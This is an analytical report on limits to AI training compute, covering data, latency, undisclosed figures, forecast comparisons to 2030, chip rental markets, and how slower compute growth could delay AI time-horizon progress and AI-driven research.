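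However, a developer doesn't have to train the design that needs the most text. If data is scarce, it can use a denser model, which is somewhat less efficient but needs 60% less text for the same compute. It can also accept a lower ratio than the best one. Running short of text therefore makes each extra FLOP less useful but doesn't stop the run. The ratios are uncertain because Nesov multiplied a measurement from one company's data by a factor from a separate set of experiments. Epoch AI's 500 trillion words is also more than twice the size of the archive Nesov used for comparison.

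#### Ways to get more data

Developers can train on the same text more than once. A 2023 study found that using the same data five times was almost as good as having five times as much, and that up to 15 repetitions still helped somewhat. Five passes over 40 trillion tokens would give 200 trillion, enough for the dense model in the first row of the table. But readers of Nesov's essay pointed out that the study used datasets of less than 1 trillion tokens. A 40-trillion-token dataset already contains most common ideas many times in different words, so repeating it may add less. Nesov replied that a developer could repeat only its best text. In the 2023 study, half of a dataset, chosen for quality and used twice, did better than the whole dataset used once.

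Epoch AI estimates that images, audio and video could triple the amount of usable data. This would allow a training run with nine times the compute, because the compute that a dataset can support rises with the square of its size. It isn't clear how much a model learns about reasoning or programming from video, and video is much harder to predict than text.

Synthetic data takes little compute to produce. Epoch AI estimates that a rack of 72 GB200 chips running Kimi K2.6 can generate at most about 400,000 tokens a second. At that rate, 30 racks, or about 2,200 chips, could generate 100 trillion tokens in 100 days. A frontier developer has hundreds of thousands of chips. But text that a model generates from what it has already learned may be of little use for training the next model. Synthetic data is more promising where a computer can check the result, as with code that has to pass a test.

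Reinforcement learning also relies on checking. The model attempts a problem many times, a program marks the answers, and training makes successful approaches more likely. This depends more on problems with checkable answers than on human text. In 2025, Nesov doubted that it could replace text, citing a study that gave models up to several hundred attempts at each problem. Models trained by reinforcement learning solved more problems than the original models when both had few attempts, but the original models overtook them somewhere between 8 and 400 attempts, depending on the test. Nesov suggested that the training might mostly bring out abilities the model already had.

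This evidence came from early reasoning models. Coding agents have improved greatly since then, which is hard to explain if reinforcement learning can produce only limited gains. But developers don't publish how much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning also uses chips less efficiently. Denain and Wu assume its utilization is less than half that of ordinary training, because the model spends most of the time generating answers. As developers move compute from training on text to reinforcement learning, the same number of chip-hours will produce fewer FLOP, so FLOP counts will understate the growth of their runs.

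### The latency wall

A developer with unlimited chips, power and data would still need a minimum amount of time to train a very large model, because training proceeds in steps. Each step processes a batch of text, measures the errors in the model's predictions, and adjusts the model's parameters before the next step begins.

**Minimum training time = (tokens ÷ tokens per batch) × minimum time per step**

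Adding chips shortens a training step only up to a point. Each layer of a model needs the result from the one before. A larger model usually has more layers and spreads over more chips, which have to exchange results within each layer. Passing results between layers and between chips takes time, however many chips the developer adds.

A run that uses 1,000 trillion tokens in batches of 100 million takes 10 million steps, or 116 days at one second a step. If a larger model needs two seconds a step, the run lasts 231 days even with perfect hardware. Doubling the batch size would bring it back to 116 days.

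But increasing the batch size helps much only up to a point, which researchers call the critical batch size. Each step's adjustment is an average over the batch, and once the batch is large enough to give a good average, more text barely improves it. Beyond that point, a developer uses more compute on each step without needing many fewer steps.

Epoch AI estimated that with current hardware layouts, these delays would cap training runs at 3×10³⁰ to 1×10³² FLOP. That is 15 to 500 times the size it projected for 2030, so latency shouldn't limit training runs this decade. If runs kept growing 4x a year after 2030, they would reach the low end of that range around 2032. Developers could raise the cap by connecting chips in different patterns, using faster links, or finding ways to benefit from larger batches.

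The estimate is for training on existing data. Reinforcement learning on long tasks adds a different delay, because a model has to write its answer before anyone can check it. At 35 tokens a second, a typical speed for large models in 2026, an attempt of 1 million tokens takes about eight hours. If every adjustment to the model had to wait for such attempts to finish, a 100-day run would allow only about 300 adjustments. Developers can run many attempts at once and adjust the model before all of them finish, but more chips won't make a single attempt much faster.

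### Missing figures

Developers of the most capable models have largely stopped publishing how much compute they use to train them. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) collected the public record for 62 AI systems up to August 12, 2026. All 35 open-weight systems, whose parameters anyone can download, had a training-compute figure or estimate. Of the 27 closed systems, 19 had none, including all those from 2026.

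Costa chose the 62 systems and doesn't present them as a complete list, so the exact proportions don't apply to the whole industry. But the missing figures belong to the companies with the most compute, so a trend fitted only to models with known compute would increasingly describe smaller developers.

Even less data is available for linking compute to ability. The evaluation group METR measures the length of task that a model can complete half the time, and Costa found such a measurement for 26 systems, all closed. Only seven of them also had a compute figure.

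Epoch AI's growth rate of 5x a year for frontier language models has a 90% confidence interval of 4x to 6x. The interval reflects the scatter in the known runs and gives little information about what happened after the published figures end. If growth continued at 4x to 5x a year after Grok 4 came out in July 2025, the largest run by December 2026 would be about 4×10²⁷ to 5×10²⁷ FLOP. If growth stopped, the largest would still be 5×10²⁶. The published figures don't show which case is right, and the two differ by a factor of eight to ten.

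The higher figure was at least possible given OpenAI's chip count. A 100-day run of that size needs roughly 600,000 to 700,000 H100e, or 35–40% of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. By late 2026, after OpenAI had roughly tripled its compute spending, the same run would need a much smaller share of its chips. But a developer with enough chips for a record run may choose not to do one, as GPT-5 shows.

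Filings for public share offerings provide some of the missing information. Denain and Wu based their estimates for MiniMax and Z.ai on them, and hoped for more information when the large American developers went public. Anthropic's prospectus gives its total compute costs, but Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) complain in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* that it doesn't show how much Anthropic pays Amazon, Google or Microsoft. That breakdown would help outsiders estimate which chips Anthropic uses and how many. To work out the size of a training run, they would also need to know how many of those chips it used and for how long.

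## Where the forecasts diverge, and which limit binds when

Few published figures exist for recent training runs, so most forecasts of run size can't be checked directly. But the forecasters also predicted chip sales, power use, spending and revenue, which have a public record up to late 2026.

### Six forecasts in one unit

The main forecasts to 2030 use different units. Epoch AI's 2024 report gives the size of a training run, Dean counts the world's chips, Edelman and Ho count dollars, and OpenAI plans in gigawatts. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a September 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, extends current trends and projects that the largest models of 2030 will use 1,000 times the compute of the largest in 2025.

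The table converts each forecast into the largest training run it implies for 2030, in 8-bit FLOP. Where a forecaster gives only a developer's total compute, the conversion assumes the developer uses a quarter of its chips for 100 days at 40% utilization. On that assumption, a developer would need about 115 million H100e in total for a run of 2×10²⁹ FLOP.

| Forecast | Date | What sets the pace | Yearly growth at first | Slows after | Yearly growth later | Largest run in 2030 |
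|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, scaling to 2030 | 2024 | Electricity, then chips | 4x | Not before 2030 | – | 2×10²⁹ |
| Epoch AI, *AI in 2030* | September 2025 | Investment | 4–5x | Not before 2030 | – | 5×10²⁹ |
| Dean, for *AI 2027* | April 2025 | Packaging and memory, then wafers | 3.4x | 2027 | 1.9x | 2×10²⁹ |
| *Slowdown After 2028* | 2025 | Money | 3.55x | 2028 | 1.4x | 2×10²⁹ |
| Edelman and Ho | 2025 | Lead times | 2.4x | Gradually | 1.9x | 9×10²⁸ |
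| OpenAI's plans | 2026 | Its own contracts | 3.3x | 2027 | 1.8x | 2×10²⁹ |

Some of these entries extend what the forecaster published. Dean's forecast stops at the end of 2027, with 100 million H100e worldwide. Continuing at the slower rates Dean expects after that gives about 660 million at the end of 2030. The table keeps the leading company's share at the 15–20% Dean gives it in 2027. For Edelman and Ho, the table applies their lead-time rule to OpenAI's spending and adds 30% a year for better chips. OpenAI's 30 gigawatts would power about 115 million H100e if its chips do a third more work per watt each year.

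Four of the six forecasts give 2×10²⁹ FLOP, but they aren't independent. Dean's forecast and Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* both take their rate of chip improvement from Epoch AI's data. Some of the agreement is also coincidence. Nesov expects the largest system of 2026 to be able to train a model using about 8×10²⁷ FLOP in 8-bit terms. A path that grows 4x a year and reaches 2×10²⁹ in 2030 is at only 8×10²⁶ in 2026. Nesov's path starts ten times higher and then slows, so the two meet in 2030.

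The forecasts differ much more in growth rates than in levels. Until 2027, everyone except Edelman and Ho expects growth of more than 3x a year. The paths separate in 2028, when growth falls to about 2x or less under both OpenAI's plans and Dean's rates. Nesov expects a slowdown a year later, and Epoch AI's two reports project none before 2030. If each path kept its 2030 growth rate for two more years, the largest run would grow 16-fold at Epoch AI's 4x and about twofold at Nesov's 1.4x.

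### Why they part around 2028

Nesov argues that AI scaling will slow once spending stops growing. GPT-4 trained in 2022 on about 24,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, was due to have 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips in 2026, with about 160 times the computing speed, an increase of 3.55x a year. The cost of the largest system rose from $4–5 billion in 2024 to $22–28 billion in 2026, or 2.35x a year. At that pace a system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov finds just about plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which Nesov thinks can't happen unless AI has become far more capable by then. Once spending stops growing, computing speed would increase only as chips improve, at 1.4x a year. Training systems would become 2,000 times faster between 2022 and 2028, and the next 2,000-fold increase would take another 22 years.

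Nesov's ceiling looks too low given the figures from 2026. A $770 billion system that lasts five years costs about $154 billion a year before interest. OpenAI spent about $50 billion on compute in 2026, and if that grew by half every year, it would reach about $250 billion in 2030. The system would take about 60% of that, which is too much for one run, though a company could conceivably spend that much.

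A reader of the essay replied with a supply-based calculation. Over the next three years, the reader expected chips to improve 1.35x a year, chip production to grow 1.65x a year, and the largest run's share to grow 1.5x a year, for a combined 3.4x a year. This nearly matches Nesov's 3.55x, because a developer's share rises when its spending grows faster than the industry's. In the long run, the reader expected the share to stop growing, chip production to slow to 1.3x a year, and chips to improve 1.2x a year, for about 1.56x a year. The reader attributed part of the remaining difference to profit margins, which would fall if investment slowed. Nesov answered that margins make up at most 60% of a system's cost, so removing them would shorten the 22 years by less than three.

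Both calculations include the same one-time gains from spare factory capacity and from leading developers' rising share of chips.

*AI in 2030* is more optimistic because Epoch AI lets the largest training run's share of the world's installed AI compute keep rising. It expects installed compute to grow 2.3x a year, or about 64-fold in five years, while the largest run grows 1,000-fold. A frontier run occupied about 2.5% of installed compute in 2025. If run length and number format stayed the same, the largest run in 2030 would occupy 39%. Lengthening runs by 20% a year and switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers could reduce that to about 8%. Even then, a developer that used a quarter of its chips for the run would need about 31% of the world's compute, more than OpenAI and Anthropic together had at the end of 2025.

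### Checking the forecasts against 2025 and 2026

| Forecaster | Quantity | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dean | World total at the end of 2025 | 18 million H100e | About 20 million sold, 12–16 million running |
| Dean | Growth of that total in 2025 | 2.1x | About 3x |
| Dean | OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 | About 1.6 million H100e | 1.7 million |
| Dean | Power for AI data centers in 2025 | 15 GW | About 30 GW |
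| Dean | Growth of AI data center spending in 2026 | 50% | Hyperscaler capex up 70–87% |
| Dean | Leading developer's run-rate revenue, end of 2026 | $50 billion | About $68 billion (Anthropic, third quarter) |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Growth of US AI power capacity | 1.5x a year | About 2.2x a year to the end of 2025 |
| Epoch AI, *AI in 2030* | Growth of world compute | 2.3x a year | 2.6x to mid-2026 |
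| Epoch AI, *AI in 2030* | Growth of developers' revenue | 3x a year | About 4x in 2026 (OpenAI and Anthropic) |
| Edelman and Ho | Growth of OpenAI's compute spending | 2.2x a year, slowing | About 3x in 2026 |
| *Slowdown After 2028* | Largest training system of 2026 | 1.1 million H100e | 1.1 million H100e at Colossus 2 |

Almost every miss is in the same direction. The forecasters expected a fast expansion, and the real one was faster.

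The forecasters did better on chips than on money or power. Dean's total for the end of 2025 was 10% below the number of chips sold, and Nesov's figure for the largest system was about right. Factories take years to expand, so a forecaster who knows their expansion plans can estimate the next year's output fairly well. Spending can change much faster. Dean expected AI data centers to cost $600 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027, but spending was already approaching an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026.

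Dean's total was partly lucky, however. Dean estimated the world's stock at 8.5 million H100e at the end of 2024, but if the stock tripled to 20 million in 2025, it was only about 6.7 million at the start of that year. Dean's starting figure was too high and the expected growth too low, and the two errors mostly canceled out. The same growth error over two more years would have halved the estimate for 2027.

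The chip industry also expected less growth than it got. When Dean wrote in April 2025, TSMC was forecasting AI demand to grow 50% a year and SK Hynix about 60%. Hyperscalers' capex grew 70% a year or more. Manufacturers that had planned for the lower figures were short of capacity in 2026, so their cautious forecasts helped cause the shortage.

In 2024, Epoch AI wrongly expected power to limit AI scaling before chips did. US AI power capacity grew from about 3 GW at the end of 2023 to perhaps 15 GW two years later, half of what Epoch AI had expected for 2030, while packaging and then memory held back chip production. Its 2024 report did correctly identify packaging and memory as the constraints at the time.

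### Telling which limit binds

A forecaster can't see a binding limit directly, but each one leaves different evidence in prices and in what goes unused.

| Binding limit | Cost of renting chips | What goes unused | Other signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip supply | Rises, or stays flat as better chips come out | Almost nothing | Long waits, customers paying in advance, dearer memory |
| Electricity and buildings | Rises for chips that are already running | Chips with nowhere to plug in | Unsold servers, high prices for sites with power |
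| Customer demand | Falls | Running chips | Developers subletting capacity and canceling orders |
| Finance | Can go either way | Planned sites that have customers but no loan | Jumps in cloud companies' borrowing costs |

If new chips give 30% more compute per dollar each year, the rent on an old chip should fall by about 23% a year even when supply and demand are balanced. A flat rent is therefore a sign of shortage, and a 10% fall in one month equals nearly five months of normal decline.

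A fall in rents also doesn't show whether buyers lost interest or sellers got more chips, but the number of chips rented helps to tell which happened. If customers rent more chips as rents fall, new supply has probably arrived, and if they rent fewer, demand has weakened.

Following one price index over time is safer than comparing two. In November 2026 the market rate for an H200 was $6.53 an hour, while EconoTimes reported $2.74 for an H100 in October. The H200 has more memory but the same computing speed. A gap that large probably reflects different kinds of contracts and customers as well as the extra memory.

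### From 2023 to late 2026

In 2023, Nvidia's AI sales rose more than fourfold, according to Epoch AI, although the hyperscalers' total capex fell slightly. Buyers waited tens of weeks for H100s, yet TSMC's advanced processor lines reportedly ran at as little as 70% of capacity at times. The limit was therefore in packaging and memory.

In 2024, TSMC more than doubled its packaging capacity, but packaging remained the main limit. Compute per dollar barely improved until the middle of the year, so sellers didn't have to cut prices. Some developers found it faster to buy chips than to rent them. Edelman and Ho note that xAI tried to work with Oracle's cloud for Grok 3, then bought its own chips to speed up training.

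In 2025, the world's compute tripled, and Nvidia's Blackwell chips lowered its price. By the second half of the year, memory was the binding limit. Microsoft had chips it couldn't plug in, but this was evidence of a power shortage only at that company.

**January to October 2026.** The evidence points to chip supply as the binding limit in this period. Chip rents had risen about 30% by May. 华尔街见闻's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026) describes SemiAnalysis data showing that leading developers and hyperscalers had locked up almost all new chips in contracts of up to five years. The market for leases of under three years nearly stopped. The cloud company Nebius then raised its hourly rates for four Nvidia chips by 17–21% from October 1, as Scott (2026) reported in *Nebius Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%*.

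The first signs of a finance limit appeared in October. CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out Nvidia chips, had $35.6 billion of debt at the end of June. Bonds it sold that month paying 9.675% yielded about 15% by the middle of October, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026).

But CoreWeave's customers were still eager for capacity. *CoreWeave, the Sum of the Deals* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) quotes the company's managers as saying in November that customers had paid in advance on 70% of the year's deals, sometimes for the whole contract. CoreWeave expected to collect about $9 billion this way in three months. It also said it wouldn't issue unsecured bonds at current yields. Although lenders were worried about CoreWeave, its customers were concerned enough about getting chips to lend it money themselves.

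**November and December 2026.** Rents on Nvidia's top chips began to fall. SemiAnalysis found that contract rents for the B300 and GB300 dropped 10% in November, the first monthly fall on record for most of those contracts. 财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026) cites a report in The Information that rents on multi-year contracts for some top chips had fallen 30–40% in a few weeks.

Parekh lists several price drops. SpaceX lowered the rent on small clusters of Blackwell chips from $15–15.50 an hour to $10–12, about what Anthropic and Google already paid. Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, which SpaceX then offered at about $5 an hour, 23% below the market rate. An index of actual B300 rental deals fell 24% from mid-October.

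There are three explanations, and each matches a different row of the table of signs.

New supply is the best documented. SemiAnalysis counts more than 600 megawatts from Nvidia's cloud partners, mostly for leases of one to three years, and about 300 megawatts that overseas customers gave up because of new US export rules. SpaceX is building 3 gigawatts, some of it for short leases. The first two sources total only about 3% of the 30 gigawatts the industry was adding in 2026, but they reached a market with almost no other chips for sale. Buyers could now reserve 20,000 GB300s for February 2027. SemiAnalysis says more deals are taking place at the lower prices, which is what new supply should produce.

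Some evidence also supports weaker demand as an explanation. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cites brokers who say some startups are quietly subletting capacity they had overcommitted to. OpenAI's flat autumn revenue is also consistent with weaker demand.

A shortage of data centers could also be lowering prices. 财联社 also names more expensive financing and data center delays as reasons AI companies want fewer Nvidia chips, and The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a "sudden overhang of supply". Buyers without a site won't order servers, however many customers they have. Clusters already running would then get more expensive while uninstalled servers got cheaper.

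Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, said that rents were falling for deployments of roughly 5,000 chips or fewer and rising for large, tightly connected clusters, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026). SpaceX was also looking to rent GB300s to run its Grok models, and would accept only chips that were already switched on. Musk has a financial interest in high rents, but SpaceX's own search for capacity is harder to dismiss.

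Overall, the evidence suggests that chips and power still limited the largest buyers in early December 2026, while small buyers had more choice. B200 rents were still 48% higher than in late August. Falling rents on large clusters, or hyperscalers cutting their chip orders, would be much better evidence that demand had become the limit.

### Combining the limits

A developer's compute is the smallest of three quantities:

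**Developer's compute = the smallest of (what it can afford, its attainable share of the world's chips, its attainable share of the chips that can be powered)**

For the industry as a whole, whether money or supply binds depends on how fast spending has to grow to buy everything the factories make:

**Break-even growth of spending = growth of chip supply ÷ growth of compute per dollar**

If supply grows 2.6x a year and compute per dollar improves 1.3x, spending has to double every year to buy it all. If spending grows faster than that, buyers bid up prices and supply is the limit. If it grows more slowly, chips go unsold or get cheaper, and money is the limit.

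| Growth of supply | Compute per dollar stays flat | Improves 1.3x | Improves 1.5x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0x | 2.0x | 1.5x | 1.3x |
| 2.6x | 2.6x | 2.0x | 1.7x |
| 3.0x | 3.0x | 2.3x | 2.0x |

Money-based and supply-based forecasts agreed so well for 2024 and 2025 partly because hyperscalers could buy about 2.5x as much compute each year, and chip sales grew at the same rate. Their capex was growing 1.7x a year, and compute per dollar was improving about 1.5x. If compute per dollar improves only 1.3x a year from now on, the same capex growth will buy about 2.2x as much compute each year.

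Spending and chip supply look close to balanced in 2027. JPMorgan estimated in June 2026 that shipments of AI chips would rise from 10.1 million in 2025 to 16.3 million in 2026 and 23.3 million in 2027, a 43% increase in 2027. If the average chip is also 35% more powerful, that is 1.9x as much compute as in 2026, and TrendForce's shipment forecast gives 2.1x. If each dollar buys 1.3x as much compute, buyers would have to raise their spending by about 50–60% to absorb the supply. Forecasts of hyperscaler capex growth for 2027 run from about 37% to 60%, so spending is slightly more likely than not to fall short, which fits the drop in rents in November. If higher memory prices cancel the gain in compute per dollar, the shortfall will be larger.

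#### Three cases to 2030

The cases below follow one leading developer that has 5 million H100e at the end of 2026, about 12% of the world's total, and spent $50 billion on compute that year. They use these assumptions:

- Chip supply grows 2.6x a year.
- Compute per dollar improves 1.3x a year.
- The developer can get at most 25% of the world's compute. This is half of a 50% share for OpenAI and Anthropic together.
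- The world adds 50 GW of AI capacity in 2027 and 70 GW in 2028, as Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis expects, then 90 GW and 110 GW.
- The average installed chip does a third more work per watt each year.

Each cell gives the developer's compute at the end of the year in millions of H100e, with the limit that sets it.

| Year | Most the chip supply allows | Most the power supply allows | Spending grows 3x a year | Spending grows 2x a year | Spending grows 1.5x a year |
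|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 27 | 26 | 20 (money) | 13 (money) | 10 (money) |
| 2028 | 70 | 56 | 56 (power) | 34 (money) | 19 (money) |
| 2029 | 183 | 113 | 113 (power) | 88 (money) | 37 (money) |
| 2030 | 475 | 211 | 211 (power) | 211 (power) | 72 (money) |

A developer that triples its spending every year runs into the power limit in 2028. Its compute grows 3.9x in 2027 but only about 1.9x in 2030, and most of the extra money goes to outbidding others for the same capacity. It would also be trying to spend $1.35 trillion in 2029, more than the entire industry's capex in 2026.

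At the break-even rate, the developer keeps its 12% share of chip supply until power becomes the limit in 2030, when it would be spending $800 billion a year. At 1.5x a year, money is the limit throughout.

OpenAI's plans are closest to the slowest case. It expects to spend about $750 billion on compute through 2030, which implies that annual spending grows nearly 1.6x a year from $50 billion. But its plan for 30 GW implies about 115 million H100e, which would cost about $900 billion if compute per dollar improves 1.3x a year. The two plans match only if compute per dollar improves about 1.4x a year, which was the long-run trend before memory prices rose.

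With the same conversion as before, the slowest case allows a training run of about 1.2×10²⁹ FLOP in 2030, and the two faster cases allow about 3.6×10²⁹. Epoch AI's 2024 estimate of 2×10²⁹ is in the middle of that range.

#### What would change the result

The supply limit binds sooner if a developer's maximum share of the world's compute is lower. At a maximum of 15%, supply would start to hold back the fastest-spending developer in 2027 instead of 2028, and a developer spending at the break-even rate in 2029 instead of 2030.

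Whether chips or power is the binding limit has a fairly small effect on the developer's ceiling. If chip output slows after 2027, as Dean expects, the world will have about 730 million H100e at the end of 2030, compared with the 840 million that the power assumption allows. Chips would then be the binding limit, and the developer's ceiling would fall from 211 million to about 180 million H100e.

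Falling prices could hide a shortage of money for a while. Suppose chip supply grows 2.6x a year and total spending grows 1.5x. Chip makers would have to sell each year's output for about 25% less than the normal improvement in chips implies, or make fewer chips. They have room to cut prices. One reader of Nesov's essay estimated that removing most of Nvidia's profit margin would lower the cost of a data center by 30–60%, which would cover the shortfall for one to three years. During that time, developers' compute would keep growing almost as fast as supply, even though money had become the limit. The shortage would appear in rents and Nvidia's margins well before it affected the number of chips.

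## What slower compute growth would do to AI timelines

In most forecasts, the leading developers' compute grows about 2x a year by the end of the decade, down from 3x or 4x. AI models will probably improve more slowly as a result, but forecasters disagree about how much. A large part of AI progress comes from better training methods, which produce more capable models with the same compute. If researchers find those methods mainly by running experiments, a chip shortage would slow that progress too. If they find them mainly by having ideas and writing code, AI systems that do the same work could keep progress going.

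### A model of time horizons

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker take the first view. They start from two trends. METR's time horizon, the length of task a model completes with a 50% success rate, doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. OpenAI's compute for research and training grew at nearly the same rate.

Their model has two equations. The first links a model's time horizon to its training compute and to the efficiency of the algorithms that trained it:

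**Time horizon ∝ (training compute × algorithmic efficiency)^0.45**

Ten times as much training compute with the same algorithms therefore gives a time horizon about 2.8 times as long. The second equation describes how algorithms improve:

**Growth rate of algorithmic efficiency ∝ (experimental compute)^λ ÷ (algorithmic efficiency)^β**

More experiments find improvements faster, but each improvement makes the next one harder to find. If experimental compute grows steadily, the two effects come into balance, and efficiency grows λ/β times as fast as compute. For OpenAI, that ratio is about 0.95.

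Suppose a developer's research and training compute grows 4x a year, which is two doublings. Algorithmic efficiency doubles about 1.9 times in the same year, so the product of the two doubles about 3.9 times. Multiplying by 0.45 gives about 1.8 doublings of the time horizon, or one every seven months, as METR measured. If compute grows only 2x a year, algorithmic efficiency also doubles half as often, and the time horizon doubles every 14 months.

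This result depends on the second equation, which has a term for chips but none for researchers. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker chose it because it is plausible and keeps the mathematics simple. They note that this equation rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve AI algorithms faster and faster on a fixed number of chips.

### The test on Llama and Qwen

The first equation predicts that, among models trained with the same algorithms but different amounts of compute, a plot of time horizon against compute should be a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Outsiders can check this with Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, which each come in several sizes trained in nearly the same way. Whitfill and colleagues ran the Llama models on METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does. They also estimated time horizons from scores on other benchmarks.

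A single slope fitted to all 30 data points explained 90.6% of the variation within each combination of model family and benchmark. The line flattened somewhat for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained all three sizes of Llama on the same amount of text. Correcting for this raised the explained variation to 94.9%.

The test covers about four orders of magnitude of compute but only two families of models, and its authors don't consider it decisive. It also provides no evidence about the second equation. The models in each family share the same algorithms, so comparing them can't show whether chips or researchers produced those algorithms.

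A curve that flattens at the top fits slightly better still, at 97.2%. With this curve, each further gain takes more compute, so a slowdown delays models that can do one-week tasks by seven years, compared with two years with the straight line.

### Projected delays

To forecast time horizons, Whitfill and colleagues used the OpenAI spending projections that The Information reported in September 2025, and assumed that compute per dollar would keep improving at its past rate. Under these assumptions, OpenAI's compute grows at about its old pace until 2028 and then slows. Models reach a 50% success rate on one-month tasks in 2033 instead of 2029, and an 80% success rate seven years later than the trend suggests. The delay is longer for 80% because that milestone is further away, so more of the progress toward it falls in the years of slower growth.

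The September 2025 story reported OpenAI's computing costs as $350 billion, but by August 2026 the company expected to spend about $750 billion through 2030. The two totals may not cover exactly the same things, but the newer plan is clearly higher. Spending grew about 3x in 2026. With compute per dollar improving 1.3x a year, that buys about 3.9x as much compute, close to the old trend.

The table applies the model to three growth rates. The last column shows how long AI would take to go from tasks of two and a half hours to tasks of a month (about 160 working hours).

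| Case | Growth of compute | Time horizon doubles every | Two and a half hours to one month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent trend | 4x a year | 7 months | 3.4 years |
| OpenAI's plan to 2030 (spending up 1.6x a year) | 2.1x a year | 13 months | 6.4 years |
| Flat spending | 1.3x a year | 36 months | 18 years |

Higher spending in 2026 gives the developer a head start but doesn't change how fast its compute grows during the slowdown. A developer that enters the slowdown with twice as much compute is about 11 months ahead from then on, because compute growing 2.1x a year takes that long to double. If OpenAI's whole compute path is now twice as high as the one in the paper, one-month tasks would arrive in about 2032 instead of 2033. The slowdown would still delay them by about three years.

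A bigger problem for the model is that time horizons are now growing faster than their old trend. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on METR's updated data, puts the doubling time for recent AI models at about 3.5 months, or roughly 10x growth a year. The model could produce that rate only if compute grew more than 13x a year. OpenAI's compute grew 4.5x in 2025, so something other than the amount of compute was speeding up progress.

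The two candidates are reinforcement learning, which developers began to scale up quickly in 2024, and AI itself. Epoch AI found that on three of four measures, reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, have improved two to three times as fast as earlier models. The fourth showed no acceleration. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, expected the boost from reinforcement learning to fade once it took up most of the training compute. In that case time horizons would return to the slower trend, and the model's forecast would be more useful.

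### Adding researchers

Whitfill and colleagues also tested a version in which research labor matters, giving labor about two-thirds of the weight in algorithmic progress and experimental compute one-third. OpenAI's staff grew 1.6x a year. In this version, halving the growth of compute cuts the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%, because labor grows slowly and training compute still counts in full.

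AI systems that do research could change this, since their number doesn't depend on hiring. With the same weights, if compute growth fell from 4x to 2x a year, research labor would have to grow about 6.7x a year instead of 1.6x to keep progress at its old speed. A one-time tenfold increase in labor would cover the shortfall for about a year and a half. After that, progress would slow unless AI kept research labor growing about 6.7x a year.

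Even this may overstate how well labor can make up for missing compute, because the formula lets a developer replace any number of chips with enough researchers. Researchers with no chips can't find out which of their ideas work. Epoch AI also warns that much of the measured progress in algorithms may come from a few methods that work better at larger scale. Without larger training runs, developers would gain less from those methods.

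All of these estimates are rough. According to Epoch AI, relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change some estimates of software progress nearly tenfold. The Llama and Qwen slopes imply that algorithms improve about 3.5x a year, but the 95% confidence interval is about 1.9x to 37x.

### How AI research could outrun the slowdown

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), an update by the team behind *AI 2027*, includes both chips and labor. It first extends METR's time horizons to predict when AI will be able to replace a developer's entire coding staff. It then predicts when AI will match the best human researchers at research taste, which means choosing experiments well and learning the right lessons from them. After that point, AI does all the research and may improve itself.

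Faster coding alone doesn't lead to runaway progress in this model, because the developer doesn't have enough chips to test all the code. Better research taste helps more, since it increases what researchers learn from each experiment. The outcome depends on whether AI's research taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find.

In the model's median case, with only taste improving, each doubling of AI's contribution to research speed takes 20% longer than the one before. But in 38% of simulations the doublings get faster, and in 17% they speed up at least as much as in the *AI 2027* forecast, where each took about 30% less time than the last. The table shows how much the change in doubling time matters if the first doubling takes six months.

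| Each doubling takes | Time for 5 doublings | Time for 10 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 30% less time than the last | 17 months | 19 months |
| The same time | 30 months | 60 months |
| 20% more time than the last | 45 months | 13 years |

In the first row, a developer could receive no new chips and still get through ten doublings in less than two years. In the last row, progress fades, and the developer needs more compute to continue. Some of the model's simulations end this way after a burst of self-improvement.

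The forecasters do think chips matter. Their median date for automating coding moved from about 2027 to late 2031 when they replaced the *AI 2027* version of the model. They attribute about one year of that delay to slower expected growth in compute and staff, and another year to counting experimental compute as an input at all. They attribute the largest part, about two years, to lower estimates of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding.

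### Evidence from late 2026

The best evidence on that last point comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data on benchmarks, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about fifteen employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), they were also confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration.

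The central figure of 1.9x comes from Anthropic's own version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Other reasonable analyses of the data give 1.1x to 2.9x, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4x. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's older models may have been better than their scores suggested, which would make the recent improvement look too large, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the reasons for the 80%, so outsiders can't check that number, which is the most important one here.

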